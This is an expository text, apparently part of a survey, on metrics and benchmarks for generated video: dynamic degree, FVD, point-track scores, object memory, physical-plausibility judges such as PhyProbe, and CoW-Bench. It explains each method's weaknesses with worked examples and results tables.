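Huang and colleagues knew that a nearly static scene could "cheat" their consistency scores, and added a score called dynamic degree. A program estimates the flow between consecutive frames and averages the largest 5% of values, so that a small moving object still counts. If the result is above a threshold, the video counts as dynamic. A model's dynamic degree is the share of its videos that do. These are the results for the four models in the original paper:

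| Model | Subject consistency (%) | Motion smoothness (%) | Dynamic degree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 92.19 | 96.47 | 42.22 |
| LaVie | 91.41 | 96.38 | 49.72 |
| ModelScope | 89.87 | 95.79 | 66.39 |
| VideoCrafter | 86.24 | 91.79 | 89.72 |

Both consistency scores rank the four models in exactly the reverse order of dynamic degree. This is probably partly because moving things are harder to generate well, but the proof shows that stillness alone also raises the scores. The pattern persists in *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), whose method for making generated videos move more lowered subject consistency on two of the models tested, Wan2.1-1.3B and LTX-Video.

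*TSD* (2026), a paper on training faster video generators, tests the loophole directly. It damages 240 generated clips in two ways, by replacing every frame with the first one or by shuffling the frames. The flicker score is VBench's average difference between consecutive frames, rescaled so that higher is better.

| Clips | Subject | Background | Flicker | Smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
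| Original | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.69 |
| Frozen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.97 |

Frozen clips do score 0 on dynamic degree, but the score rises when the frames are shuffled, because shuffling makes everything jump. A plain average of the five columns is highest for the shuffled clips, at 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the original clips and 0.80 for the frozen ones. VBench's official total uses more scores and different weights, but any total that adds dynamic degree to the others can have the same problem.

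More motion isn't always better, even without such damage. In a user study for the same paper, 64 people compared clips from two training stages of one model. They preferred the later stage's motion in 72% of votes and the earlier stage's in 24%, although the later stage had the lower dynamic degree. *CAVC* (2026) similarly treats dynamic degree only as evidence that motion is present. Dynamic degree is most useful for checking whether a consistency score is meaningful.

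### Fréchet Video Distance

The measures so far score one clip at a time. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A network called I3D, trained to recognise human actions, turns every video into an embedding. A program then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (the spread in each direction) of each set. With R for the real videos and G for the generated ones,

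FVD = |μ_R − μ_G|² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If embeddings were single numbers, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the embeddings of real videos had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and those of generated videos had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 1² + 1² = 2.

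A set of frozen videos wouldn't automatically get the best FVD, because real videos move. How much bad motion affects FVD depends on how well the embeddings capture it. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, tested this by damaging videos in two ways. Mild warping within the frames gave an FVD of 317.10. Slightly weaker warping that differed from frame to frame, making the picture wobble visibly, gave 310.52, which is a better score even though the wobbling videos look much worse to people. A likely reason is that a network can often recognise an action from a single frame, since a swimming pool is good evidence of swimming.

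Ge and colleagues replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of videos, and FVD became more sensitive to flicker. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) explains the difference by splitting the distance into directions of the embedding space. With I3D, directions related to appearance account for more of the distance between flickering and real videos than directions related to flicker do. With VideoMAE-v2, the flicker directions account for more. An FVD figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network produced the embeddings. FVD also needs a set of real videos for comparison, and it can't identify which clips made the score worse.

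### Following points through a video

Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, removed appearance from the comparison. Their method, TRAJAN, works on point tracks, which are the paths that individual points follow through a video:

1. An existing tracker, BootsTAPIR, follows many points. For every frame it records each point's position and whether something hides it.
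2. An encoder network compresses the tracks into 128 vectors of 64 numbers each.
3. A decoder network receives the compressed tracks and one location in one frame. It predicts where the point at that location is in all the other frames, and when it is hidden. The test points are ones that the encoder didn't receive.
4. A program compares the predictions with the tracker's own record.

Allen and colleagues trained the networks on real motion, so unrealistic motion should be harder to reconstruct. The score in the last step is the Average Jaccard. For a distance limit δ,

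Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts predictions within δ of the recorded point. FP counts predicted points that are too far away or should be hidden, and FN counts recorded points that the prediction missed. Suppose ten points are visible, and the decoder places eight correctly and the other two too far away. Each misplaced point counts as both an FP and an FN, so the score is 8 / (8 + 2 + 2) = 0.67. The Average Jaccard is the mean of this score over several values of δ.

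To test the method, Allen and colleagues warped videos from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of people performing actions. One version had the same warp in every frame, and the other had a warp that changed from frame to frame. A measure sensitive to time should respond much more to the changing warp. Of the versions of the Fréchet distance they tried, the one that used TRAJAN's compressed tracks in place of I3D embeddings was the most sensitive. Among measures that score one video at a time, TRAJAN and warping error responded strongly, while measures based on appearance did not.

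Agreement with people was much weaker. Three raters judged each video from two collections of generated clips, and the table gives Spearman's ρ between each measure and their ratings:

| Measure | EvalCrafter, motion consistency | EvalCrafter, realism | VideoPhy, motion consistency | VideoPhy, realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJAN | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Warping error | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
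| I3D | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

TRAJAN is ahead everywhere, but on EvalCrafter its lead over warping error is tiny, and a ρ below 0.3 is too low to judge a single clip. The correlation is low partly because people disagree, and the spread of ratings for one video was about half the spread of one rater's scores across all videos. Averaging over many clips helps a lot. When Allen and colleagues ranked EvalCrafter's 11 models by realism, TRAJAN's ranking correlated with the human one at ρ = 0.9, compared with 0.07 for VideoMAE-v2.

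Human ratings also favor stillness. EvalCrafter's original ratings mostly followed the amount of motion, with people giving lower scores to videos that moved a lot, however realistic the motion was. Allen and colleagues therefore compared only videos with similar amounts of motion, within the half that moved most. In that comparison, the correlation (ρ) with human ratings of temporal consistency was 0.33 for TRAJAN and 0.08 for warping error. This suggests that warping error agrees with human ratings partly because both favor videos with little motion.

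TRAJAN scores each point over short stretches of time, so it can show where a video goes wrong. In one clip, a glove changes shape near the beginning, and the score drops in those frames for the points on the glove. In another, a beer glass collapses smoothly into a table, but every automatic measure rated the clip highly. The points were easy to follow, although nothing in the scene could have made the glass collapse.

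A candle that grows taller as it burns also has smooth tracks. TRAJAN was trained on real videos, so it could in principle score such motion as unusual, but a ball rolling backwards follows a path as ordinary as one rolling forwards. Measuring order requires knowing what should come first, so TC-Bench and FVScore take the expected order from the prompt.

### When the camera looks away

The simplest test of memory is to move the camera in one direction until the scene leaves the view, then reverse the movement. Zhang and colleagues did this and compared each frame on the way out with the matching frame on the way back, allowing shifts of up to 4 pixels. Matrix-Game scored 0.93, MineWorld 0.92 and Oasis 0.86. The test is fair when nothing in the scene should change, but it would penalise a model for correctly showing that a candle had burned down while out of view.

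机器之心's *世界模型评测的最大盲区，被这个新基准捅破了* (2026), a Chinese news report, illustrates the harder question with a person pouring water into a bottle. If the person glances out of the window while pouring, the water should be higher when they look back. The report covers the benchmark in *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in June.

MemoBench has 360 reference clips. Chen and colleagues made 196 of them in a game engine and filmed the other 164, which show 30 physical processes such as powder pouring. In each clip, the camera shows an object changing, turns away while the process continues, and then returns. A model receives the first frame, a text prompt and, if it accepts one, the camera path.

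The Object Reappearance Score covers the last phase. A segmentation model, SAM-3, searches each frame for the object by its text description and reports a confidence p. With n frames in the phase,

Object Reappearance Score = (sum of p over the frames where it finds the object) / n

If SAM-3 finds the object in 12 of 20 frames with a confidence of 0.9 each time, the score is 10.8 / 20 = 0.54. A second score, Continuity of Memory, is the percentage of yes/no questions about the object's identity, path and state that a video passes, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues dropped questions that the judge got wrong on the real clip or that failed to penalise known errors.

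They tested ten models. The table shows six of them, with camera control (how closely the camera's turns match the reference) and a smoothness score based on warping error:

| Model | Camera control | Smoothness | Object Reappearance | Continuity of Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 69.9 | 66.6 | 0.582 | 55.6 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 65.2 | 63.1 | 0.294 | 29.6 |
| HunyuanGameCraft | 54.2 | 51.9 | 0.266 | 48.4 |
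| LingBot-World | 37.4 | 57.6 | 0.381 | 42.1 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 17.3 | 83.6 | 0.157 | 36.5 |
| LTX-Video | 17.1 | 84.4 | 0.330 | 57.0 |

No model reached 0.6 for reappearance. LTX-Video shows the frozen-clip problem again. It hardly moves the camera, so the object never leaves the view and the clip doesn't test memory, yet it has the highest Continuity of Memory of all ten models. Matrix-Game 2.0 is almost as smooth, but it drifted into a different scene. According to the news report, LingBot-World's most common failure was a newly invented background in the game-engine clips and an object that came back looking like a different one in the filmed clips.

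The headline score doesn't test the water level, though, because SAM-3 looks for "a bottle", which is still there even if it stopped filling when the camera turned away. Only the questions and the pixel comparisons with the reference clip can detect that error. The evidence for the questions is also limited, because people's 92.9% agreement with the judge's answers was measured on real clips. A judge may be less reliable on generated clips with unusual errors.

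*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, March 2026) tests whether a process in a generated video continues while it is out of view. Its 225 tasks include a burning match and a deflating air mattress. Models that take only text and an image must cover the scene with an object or turn off the light, while models with camera control must turn the camera away and back. Ma and colleagues first discard videos in which the process never started or never left the view. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judges whether the process advanced, whether the result is physically possible, and whether the scene otherwise stayed the same. A video succeeds only if it passes all three checks.

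| Model | Process advanced (%) | Scene stayed coherent (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Genie 3 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-World | 3.4 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 0.0 | 88.2 | 0.0 |

HunyuanWorldPlay, the best model at bringing objects back in MemoBench, had the highest coherence here but never advanced a process. It seems to restore the scene just as it was, which is correct for a chair but not for a burning match. In a separate comparison, Ma and colleagues had Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate processes in full view. The process advanced in 84.6% of those videos, against 17.4% when something interrupted the view, so the models could depict the changes but usually didn't continue them out of view.

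Judging progress is difficult for people as well. On 180 videos, the judge agreed with a human annotator about progress 79.5% of the time, and two annotators agreed 74.7% of the time. Errors of this size probably don't explain the large gap between full and interrupted view, but they may explain the gap between Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro.

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later widened the tests to cover people, objects, environments and events in nine world models. *World Observer* (2026) argues that MemoBench and Ma and colleagues' benchmark both rely on a vision-language judge to decide whether an object's return looks natural, which doesn't establish where the object really went. If a pedestrian walks out of view at a steady pace, their speed and direction determine where they should be ten seconds later, but a natural-looking pedestrian in the wrong place would still pass.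 *World Observer* instead generates a panoramic video alongside the camera's view to record what happens outside the frame.

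## Physical plausibility

The pedestrian who returns in the wrong place is still the same person, but nobody walking at that speed could have got there. Clip D has a similar fault. Its ball stops on a level floor and starts again with nothing touching it, which couldn't happen, even though the video follows the prompt, the box keeps its shape, and the ball never changes or jumps.

### Where physics belongs

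One answer is that clip D lacks temporal coherence, because laws of motion connect the state of a scene at one moment with its state at the next, and any single frame of the clip could come from a correct video. The survey that divides consistency into three kinds takes this view. The definition of temporal coherence might already cover the clip, since it requires states to change continuously and the ball's speed drops to zero at once. But a real ball's speed also drops at once when it hits a wall, and a continuity requirement can't tell the two cases apart without knowledge of what can stop a ball.

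Physical plausibility could also be treated as part of spatial coherence, because some physical errors are visible in a single frame. A beam of light can leave a mirror at the wrong angle, or water can stand higher in one of two connected tubes. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests one physics concept at a time, counts object permanence and perspective as physics.

The argument for assessing physical plausibility separately is that some videos pass every other test but get the physics wrong. Hao AI Lab tested seven video models on 200 undergraduate-level science experiments and found clips with smooth motion and unchanging objects that still got the science wrong. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, scored consistency and physics separately. In their free-fall task, the ball was almost always visible and continuous. The eight models averaged 98.75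 out of 100 for consistency and 13.88 for physics, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark.

Physics is also distinct from prompt fidelity, because some prompts ask for impossible events. *PhyWorldBench* has a whole category of them.

A separate score for physical plausibility therefore seems better, but it can't be fully independent of coherence. A ball that turns green behind a box breaks physical law as well as temporal coherence, and a program can't measure the fall of a ball that vanishes halfway. Apart from ordinary film cuts, most failures of spatial or temporal coherence are also physically impossible, but many physically impossible events are coherent. It makes sense to check coherence first and then measure the physics of the videos that pass.

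### Comparison with a filmed outcome

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark. It contains 396 eight-second clips of 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the next five.

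A program marks the pixels where something moves and compares the generated clip with the real one in four ways:

- spatial overlap, which measures where things move
- spatiotemporal overlap, which measures where and when they move
- weighted spatial overlap, which measures where and how much they move
- mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels

Each overlap is the area marked in both clips divided by the area marked in either. Suppose a real ball crosses ten squares in ten frames, while in a clip like D the ball crosses five, pauses for three frames, then crosses the other five. Both balls move through the same squares for the same time, so the spatial and weighted overlaps are 1. The timing matches only in the first five of the 13 frames, so the spatiotemporal overlap is 5/13 = 0.38, and clip D would lose points mainly for being late.

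Because two takes of the same experiment differ slightly, Motamed and colleagues scaled the results so that a second real take would score 100. The best model they tested scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, scored 10.0, partly because it cut to new camera angles. Across the eight models, how realistic the videos looked did not correlate significantly with the physics score, though eight models are too few to rule out a correlation.

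The larger problem is that an experiment can have several possible outcomes. In one Physics-IQ scene, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original prompt didn't give the ball's speed, and in one generated clip the ball stopped. A slow ball might well stop short, but the comparison counts this as an error. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and acknowledge that it can mark down a valid but different outcome. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and removed irrelevant movement from 59. They also gave each clip its own score:

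score = ¼ × [min(1, r_E / v_E) + Σ min(1, v_O / r_O)]

Here v compares the generated clip with the first real take, and r compares the second take with the first. E is the squared error, and the sum covers the three overlaps O. If the two real takes overlap by 0.6 and the generated clip overlaps the first take by 0.3, that term is 0.5.

These repairs reordered the models considerably, with a Kendall's τ of 0.46 between the old and new rankings of six models. Clearer prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement, which has little to do with physics. The new score still uses one filmed outcome per clip.

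Small differences also grow over time. *WorldBench* measures how well moving objects in a generated video overlap with those in a simulated one. For one version of NVIDIA's Cosmos model, the overlap for a bouncing ball fell from 0.37 over 33 frames to 0.16 over 121. A slightly different bounce is enough to separate the generated ball from the simulated one, even if both obey the same physical laws.

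Comparing motion alone can be worse. In *VisPhyWorld*, Liang, Ku and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulation code to recreate short physics clips. Videos from Qwen3-VL-Plus, using one graphics library, had a lower optical flow error against the originals (20.8) than videos from Gemini 3 Pro using another (36.2). Yet people rated the Qwen videos 1.83 out of 5 and the Gemini videos 4.67. Liang and colleagues therefore advise against using flow error alone to measure physical plausibility.

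### Human ratings and judges trained on them

People don't need a reference video to judge physical plausibility, because they can accept any outcome that looks possible. In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), Bansal, Peng and colleagues had people rate generated videos of actions for plausibility from 1 to 5, and trained a vision-language judge to do the same.

*PHYPROBE* (2026), which presents a newer measure of the same name, tested this judge on two sets of human ratings. Its Spearman's ρ was 0.36 on VideoPhy-2's own ratings and 0.24 on VideoFeedback2's. VideoScore2, a judge from the VideoFeedback2 project, scored 0.20 on VideoPhy-2 and 0.46 on VideoFeedback2. Each judge seems to have learned, in part, how one group of raters used the scale.

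The VideoPhy-2 judge also did worse than guessing at picking the more plausible of two videos, with pairwise accuracy between 28% and 36%. Ties probably explain how accuracy can be this low when the correlation is positive. The judge's scores cluster around a few levels, so it gives many pairs the same score, which counts as an error because the human ratings in the test pairs never tie. If half of the pairs tie and the judge gets 57% of the others right, its accuracy is 0.5 × 57% = 28.5%. Accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the judge prefers implausible videos.

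Human ratings also have limits. *PHYPROBE* argues that viewers mainly notice obvious violations, and that their standards drift as generators improve. When Gao and colleagues compared annotators' ratings of videos for the same task, the annotators ranked 56.6% of 917 pairs the same way, with a tie counted as agreement only if both gave one. A judge trained on such ratings learns from noisy labels.

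### The same event under changed conditions

A model might handle a rolling ball correctly only because it has learned from many similar videos. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests this by changing one thing at a time in scenes built with a game engine. The benchmark has three events: an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. Each event appears in five scenes, with five objects and three colours or finishes. Falls and collisions are also shown from four camera positions.

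Begiristain and colleagues simulated each version three times with different physical settings, such as low, medium and high friction, to allow for different outcomes. This makes 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 900 reference videos each for falls and collisions, and 225 for the event where one object hides another. A program compares the motion in a generated video with all three outcomes and keeps the best match. Three outcomes are few, but this test is fairer than comparing with a single recording.

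Other scores measure how stable the background and each object's appearance and shape are. For physical plausibility, a vision-language model answers ten yes/no questions. The score is 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of wrong answers. A video counts as a success only if every score passes a threshold set from human ratings and no object disappears.

One of the questions is whether objects move without a force acting on them, which is the error in clip D. If that is the only wrong answer, the score is 1/2, just above the threshold of 0.49. Clip D would therefore pass on physical plausibility unless another answer was also wrong, such as the one about smooth movement. The motion comparison might still detect the pause.

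Begiristain and colleagues also measure how much each change affects a model:

sensitivity = average difference in score between versions / average difference between repeated runs

If a score differs by 0.3 between the front and side views but only by 0.1 between repeated runs, the sensitivity is 3. Changing the camera position had a large effect on quality in every model, even though it leaves the physics unchanged. Recolouring an object had the smallest effect overall, but for the weakest models the effect was still at least as large as that of rerunning the model. Low sensitivity doesn't prove good physics, because a model that always fails in the same way would also have it. Still, the models that succeeded most often were generally the least sensitive, with a Spearman's ρ of −0.87 between success rate and sensitivity.

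CRONOS also provides evidence that stable pictures don't guarantee correct events. On falls, Wan2.2 had the most stable backgrounds and the best match in motion, but it scored 0.47 for physical plausibility, just under the threshold. Larger models didn't always do better either. When both received a short opening clip, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2.5 succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the 2-billion version.

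### Surprise as a measure

Infants react to physically impossible events, and researchers have used this idea to test neural networks. V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. V-JEPA surprise is the error in these predictions. If the network predicts that the ball in clip D will keep rolling, its error should rise when the ball stops.

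The method needs no human ratings or reference video, but it did badly in *PHYPROBE*'s tests. Its pairwise accuracy ranged from 33% to 49%, and its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.07 on VideoPhy-2 and 0.12 on VideoFeedback2. When a real and a generated video began with the same image, the real one scored as more surprising about two-thirds of the time. This is probably because surprise rises with anything hard to predict, including the details of ordinary footage, while a generated clip with little movement is easy to predict.

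The embeddings contain more information than the prediction error results suggest. With the same V-JEPA 2 encoder, accuracy rose to between 60% and 81% when a small network trained on labelled examples replaced the prediction error. This network is the core of PhyProbe.

### PhyProbe

PhyProbe gives each video a violation score, where 0 means physically consistent and 1 means severely wrong. It works in three steps:

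1. A program samples 48 frames at 16 frames per second, and a pretrained encoder with 2 billion weights computes features for each frame. Training never changes these weights.
2. The program averages the features within each frame. It then takes the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each feature over the frames and joins the results into one list.
3. A scoring head, a three-layer network with about 1 million weights, turns the list into a score.

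Only the scoring head is trained, on about 371,000 pairs of videos from seven datasets. The datasets include real footage, generated videos, deliberate failures and human ratings. None of them provides both a reliable ranking and a reliable scale, so the training combines three losses.

The ranking loss covers pairs. For scores s_i and s_j, the estimated probability that video i is the more severely wrong is

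P = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

The loss is −log of the probability given to the correct answer. If the worse video scores 0.8 and the better one 0.3, P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. For two real videos the target is 0.5, which pushes their scores together. Adding 3 to both scores leaves P unchanged, so ranking alone can't determine the scale. The loss also keeps falling as the worse video's score rises further above the better one's.

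The regression loss compares the score with a human rating rescaled to 0–1. It uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows linearly for large ones, so a few bad ratings have limited influence. The anchoring loss is the score's squared distance from 0 for videos chosen as plausible, mostly real footage, and from 1 for clear failures.

The paper also reports results with each loss removed. Without regression, scores ran from −1.89 to 3.45, and without anchoring, from −0.40 to 4.13. Removing anchoring also cut accuracy on unrelated pairs of real and generated videos from 98.9% to 68.7%. But it raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.29 to 0.36 on VideoPhy-2 and from 0.60 to 0.66 on VideoFeedback2, so the fixed scale somewhat reduces agreement with people. Without the ranking loss, accuracy on VideoPhy-2 pairs fell from 66.1% to 61.9%.

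The next table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on four benchmarks, which differ in whether the pair includes a real video and in what the two videos have in common.

| Measure | Real and generated, same image and text | Real and generated, unrelated | Both generated, same text | Both generated, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy-2 judge | 28.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| V-JEPA surprise | 33.3 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 45.5 |
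| VideoScore2 | 68.7 | 60.6 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 95.2 | 86.2 | 70.5 | 73.7 |
| PhyProbe | 98.0 | 98.9 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

PhyProbe almost always identifies the real video, but this is easier than judging physics. A classifier that recognised the look of generated footage would do just as well, and the anchoring loss trains the head to give real footage a score of 0. Pairs of generated videos are a better test. PhyProbe does clearly better than guessing on these, but Gemini beats it on pairs with the same text.

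Much of PhyProbe's advantage on generated pairs also comes from training on the same kind of ratings it is tested on. Training without VideoFeedback2 lowered its accuracy on that benchmark from 75.2% to 58.0%, and training without VideoPhy-2 lowered its accuracy there from 66.1% to 58.3%. Both results are still above 50%, so the measure does learn something general.

### A relative of CLIP as the encoder

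PhyProbe's best encoder is Perception Encoder, which learned by matching images and videos with texts, much as CLIP did, so features from this kind of training can support some judgements about physics. CLIP score may miss physics mainly because of how it uses its features.

Averaging over frames accounts for only a small part of the problem. When *PHYPROBE* kept only the mean over frames and dropped the standard deviation and maximum, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 61.0% on VideoPhy-2 and from 75.2% to 73.2% on VideoFeedback2, but most of the gain over guessing remained.

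The remaining explanation is the comparison with a text. The text seldom mentions physics, whereas the scoring head learns from labelled examples which features go with implausible videos. Liang and colleagues' results fit this. In their tests, the average CLIP similarity between the frames and a written analysis of the motion was 0.27 for a system whose videos people rated 2.50 out of 5, and 0.26 for one whose videos they rated 4.67.

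This is still indirect evidence, because *PHYPROBE* didn't report results with CLIP itself, and Perception Encoder is newer and also learned from videos. V-JEPA 2, which learned without captions, did better than Perception Encoder on some measures, such as correlation on VideoFeedback2 (0.62 against 0.60).

PhyProbe may also ignore the order of frames, because it combines them using a mean, a standard deviation and a maximum, which are the same in any order. If the encoder computes each frame's features from that frame alone, the proof about shuffled frames applies to PhyProbe too, and a ball rolling backwards gets the same score as one rolling forwards. PhyProbe would then rely on flaws within frames, such as a deformed hand, and on how much the frames vary. It would score clip D like a normal clip with a few extra frames of a ball on a floor. *PHYPROBE* reports that the measure can miss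 very brief violations and sometimes gives high violation scores to real videos of unusual motion.

### Measuring the law itself

Gao and colleagues measure positions, angles and times in a generated video and test them against a known physical law. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, from collisions to melting ice, and each gives the model a starting image and a prompt.

The tests use ratios because the speed, gravity and scale in a generated video are unknown. A ball thrown at 45° with speed u under gravity g rises to a height H = u²/(4g) and lands at a distance R = u²/g, so H/R should be 1/4 whatever their values. In free fall, distance grows with the square of time, so a ball should cover a quarter of the drop in the first half of the time. A ball falling at constant speed would cover half the drop in that time. 机器之心 reports that Seedance 2.5 and Wan2.2 both generated balls that fell at nearly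 constant speed.

Most tests turn the error e into a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a is a fixed tolerance. In a test on two pendulums, a is 0.20, so an error of 20% halves the score. A vision-language judge separately rates consistency, C, and the total is

S = 0.15 × C + 0.85 × P

where P is the physics score, which counts only if C is at least 80. A perfectly consistent video with entirely wrong physics gets 15.

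Gao and colleagues tested the measurements on 480 simple animations they made to obey the physical laws. These averaged 97.5 for physics, which is good evidence that correct videos get high scores, at least in clean animations. On 917 pairs of generated videos, the physics score ranked the two videos in the same order as human raters 51.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a vision-language model that rated physics directly.

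A test of one physical law can miss violations of another. Gao and colleagues check that a rolling ball's speed equals its rate of turning times its radius. If the ball in clip D stops turning whenever it stops moving, that relation holds throughout, and the test wouldn't detect that the ball stopped without a cause.

### Current scores

According to Rädsch and colleagues, the highest score on the original Physics-IQ is 62.6, which Yuan and colleagues reached by using V-JEPA 2 to improve a generator's physics. The best score in Motamed and colleagues' tests was 29.5, so the gap between generated video and a second real take has shrunk considerably. On the verified version, Grok Imagine Video scored highest of the six models Rädsch and colleagues tested, with 34.8. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) later reported 40.4 for its own model, LingBot-Video,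 and 39.5 for Cosmos 3.

The next table compares seven of Gao and colleagues' eight models across benchmarks. All scores are out of 100, and the models started from a single image.

| Model | Last Exam in Physics | CRONOS, success rate | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | | |
| MiniMax-H3 | 54.9 | 36 | |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.5 | 19 | |
| Wan2.2 | 35.7 | 20 | 32.2 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | | 40.4 |
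| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 32.0 | 6 | 33.4 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 18.8 | 2 | |

Five models appear in both Gao and colleagues' benchmark and CRONOS, and their rankings are almost identical. Only Cosmos3-Super and Wan2.2 change places, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. This agreement is encouraging because the two benchmarks use different scenes and methods. Physics-IQ Verified agrees less well, with LingBot-Video leading by a wide margin there but scoring close to HunyuanVideo-1.5 in Gao and colleagues' tests. However, the LingBot-Video team ran its own evaluation, and differences in prompts alone can move a score by several points.

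Scores also vary greatly by phenomenon. All eight models scored at least 93 on water settling in connected vessels, which a program can check from a nearly still picture. On light reflecting from a mirror, Seedance 2.5 scored 96 and three models scored 0. No model scored above 35 on free fall. When floating ice melts, the water level should stay the same. Seedance 2.5 scored 96 on this task, and no other model scored above 15. MiniMax-H3 scored 0 because its ice never melted, which is a failure of prompt fidelity. The total score therefore partly reflects whether a model followed the prompt, even though it is based on physical measurements.

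## Scoring the three kinds separately

A failure of prompt fidelity can lower a physics total, as it did for MiniMax-H3, and anyone who reads only the total will wrongly blame the model's physics.

Scores separate the kinds of consistency if each one falls when its own property gets worse and stays put when a different property does. The direct test is controlled degradation, which means damaging a good video in one known respect and scoring it again. Let Δ(i, j) be the fall in score i after damage to property j. The leakage of property j into score i is then

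leakage = Δ(i, j) / Δ(j, j)

It should be near 0 whenever i and j differ. The falls in this example are invented:

| Damage | Fall in prompt fidelity | Fall in spatial coherence | Fall in temporal coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the colours of the ball and the box | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stretch the box as the camera moves | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Make the ball jump sideways | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

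Stretching the box also lowers the temporal score, with a leakage rate of 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. If the temporal score falls, you can't tell from that score alone whether a box stretched or a ball jumped.

Correlation across models doesn't show whether scores pass this test. Scores that pass can still rise and fall together, because better models tend to be better at everything, and a lack of correlation may only mean that one score is noisy.

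### One fault under two headings

In clip C, the ball changes size and colour behind the box, which breaks temporal coherence and necessarily violates the prompt too.

The overlap depends on the prompt's wording. If the prompt had asked only for "a ball", the only error in the same clip would be the ball's change of identity. If it had asked for a red ball that comes out larger and green, the clip would be correct. VBench's subject consistency score would be the same in all three cases because it ignores the prompt. A fair temporal score must therefore take the prompt into account to establish which changes are allowed.

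A benchmark can count a fault that affects both prompt fidelity and temporal coherence under both headings or only one. Suppose a model makes 100 clips and replaces the ball partway through 20 of them, with no other faults. Counting the fault twice gives 0.80 for prompt fidelity and 0.80 for temporal coherence, which looks like two weaknesses. Counting it once, as a temporal fault, gives 1.00 and 0.80, which makes it clear that training should target the ball's identity.

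### CoW-Bench

*The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models*, the survey that divides consistency into modal, spatial and temporal kinds, also introduces a benchmark called CoW-Bench. It tests the three kinds singly and in pairs, with 1,485 samples in 18 sub-tasks:

| Kind | Basic | Structured | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Transfer a style or material | Make one local edit | Meet many requirements at once |
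| Spatial | Planar layout | Occlusion and containment | Several views of one 3D scene |
| Temporal | Keep the same object and scene | Slow change that follows a rule | Stages in the right order |
| Modal and spatial | Put the named object in the named place | Respect "inside" and "outside" | Keep landmarks fixed as the view changes |
| Modal and temporal | Keep described attributes for a long time | Change an attribute as instructed | React to a trigger |
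| Spatial and temporal | Trace a path through a flat maze | Occlusion during motion | Travel round a 3D loop |

The maze sub-task has 50 samples and each of the others has 69 to 91. Only variables related to the target kind of consistency can vary within a CoW-Bench sub-task. CoW-Bench restricts the others, including the number of objects, background complexity, camera movement, the amount of motion and occlusion. In one temporal sample, for example, a candle must burn down over a simulated hour.

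The scoring uses a shared library of 16 atomic checks. "Identity lock" requires that nothing swaps, duplicates or replaces the target object. "Constraint non-relaxation" requires that the model hasn't replaced an unusual requirement with a more common one, as happens with the default prompts that Kang and Zwicker studied. Other checks cover occlusion order, the order of stages, and whether several views could show the same 3D scene.

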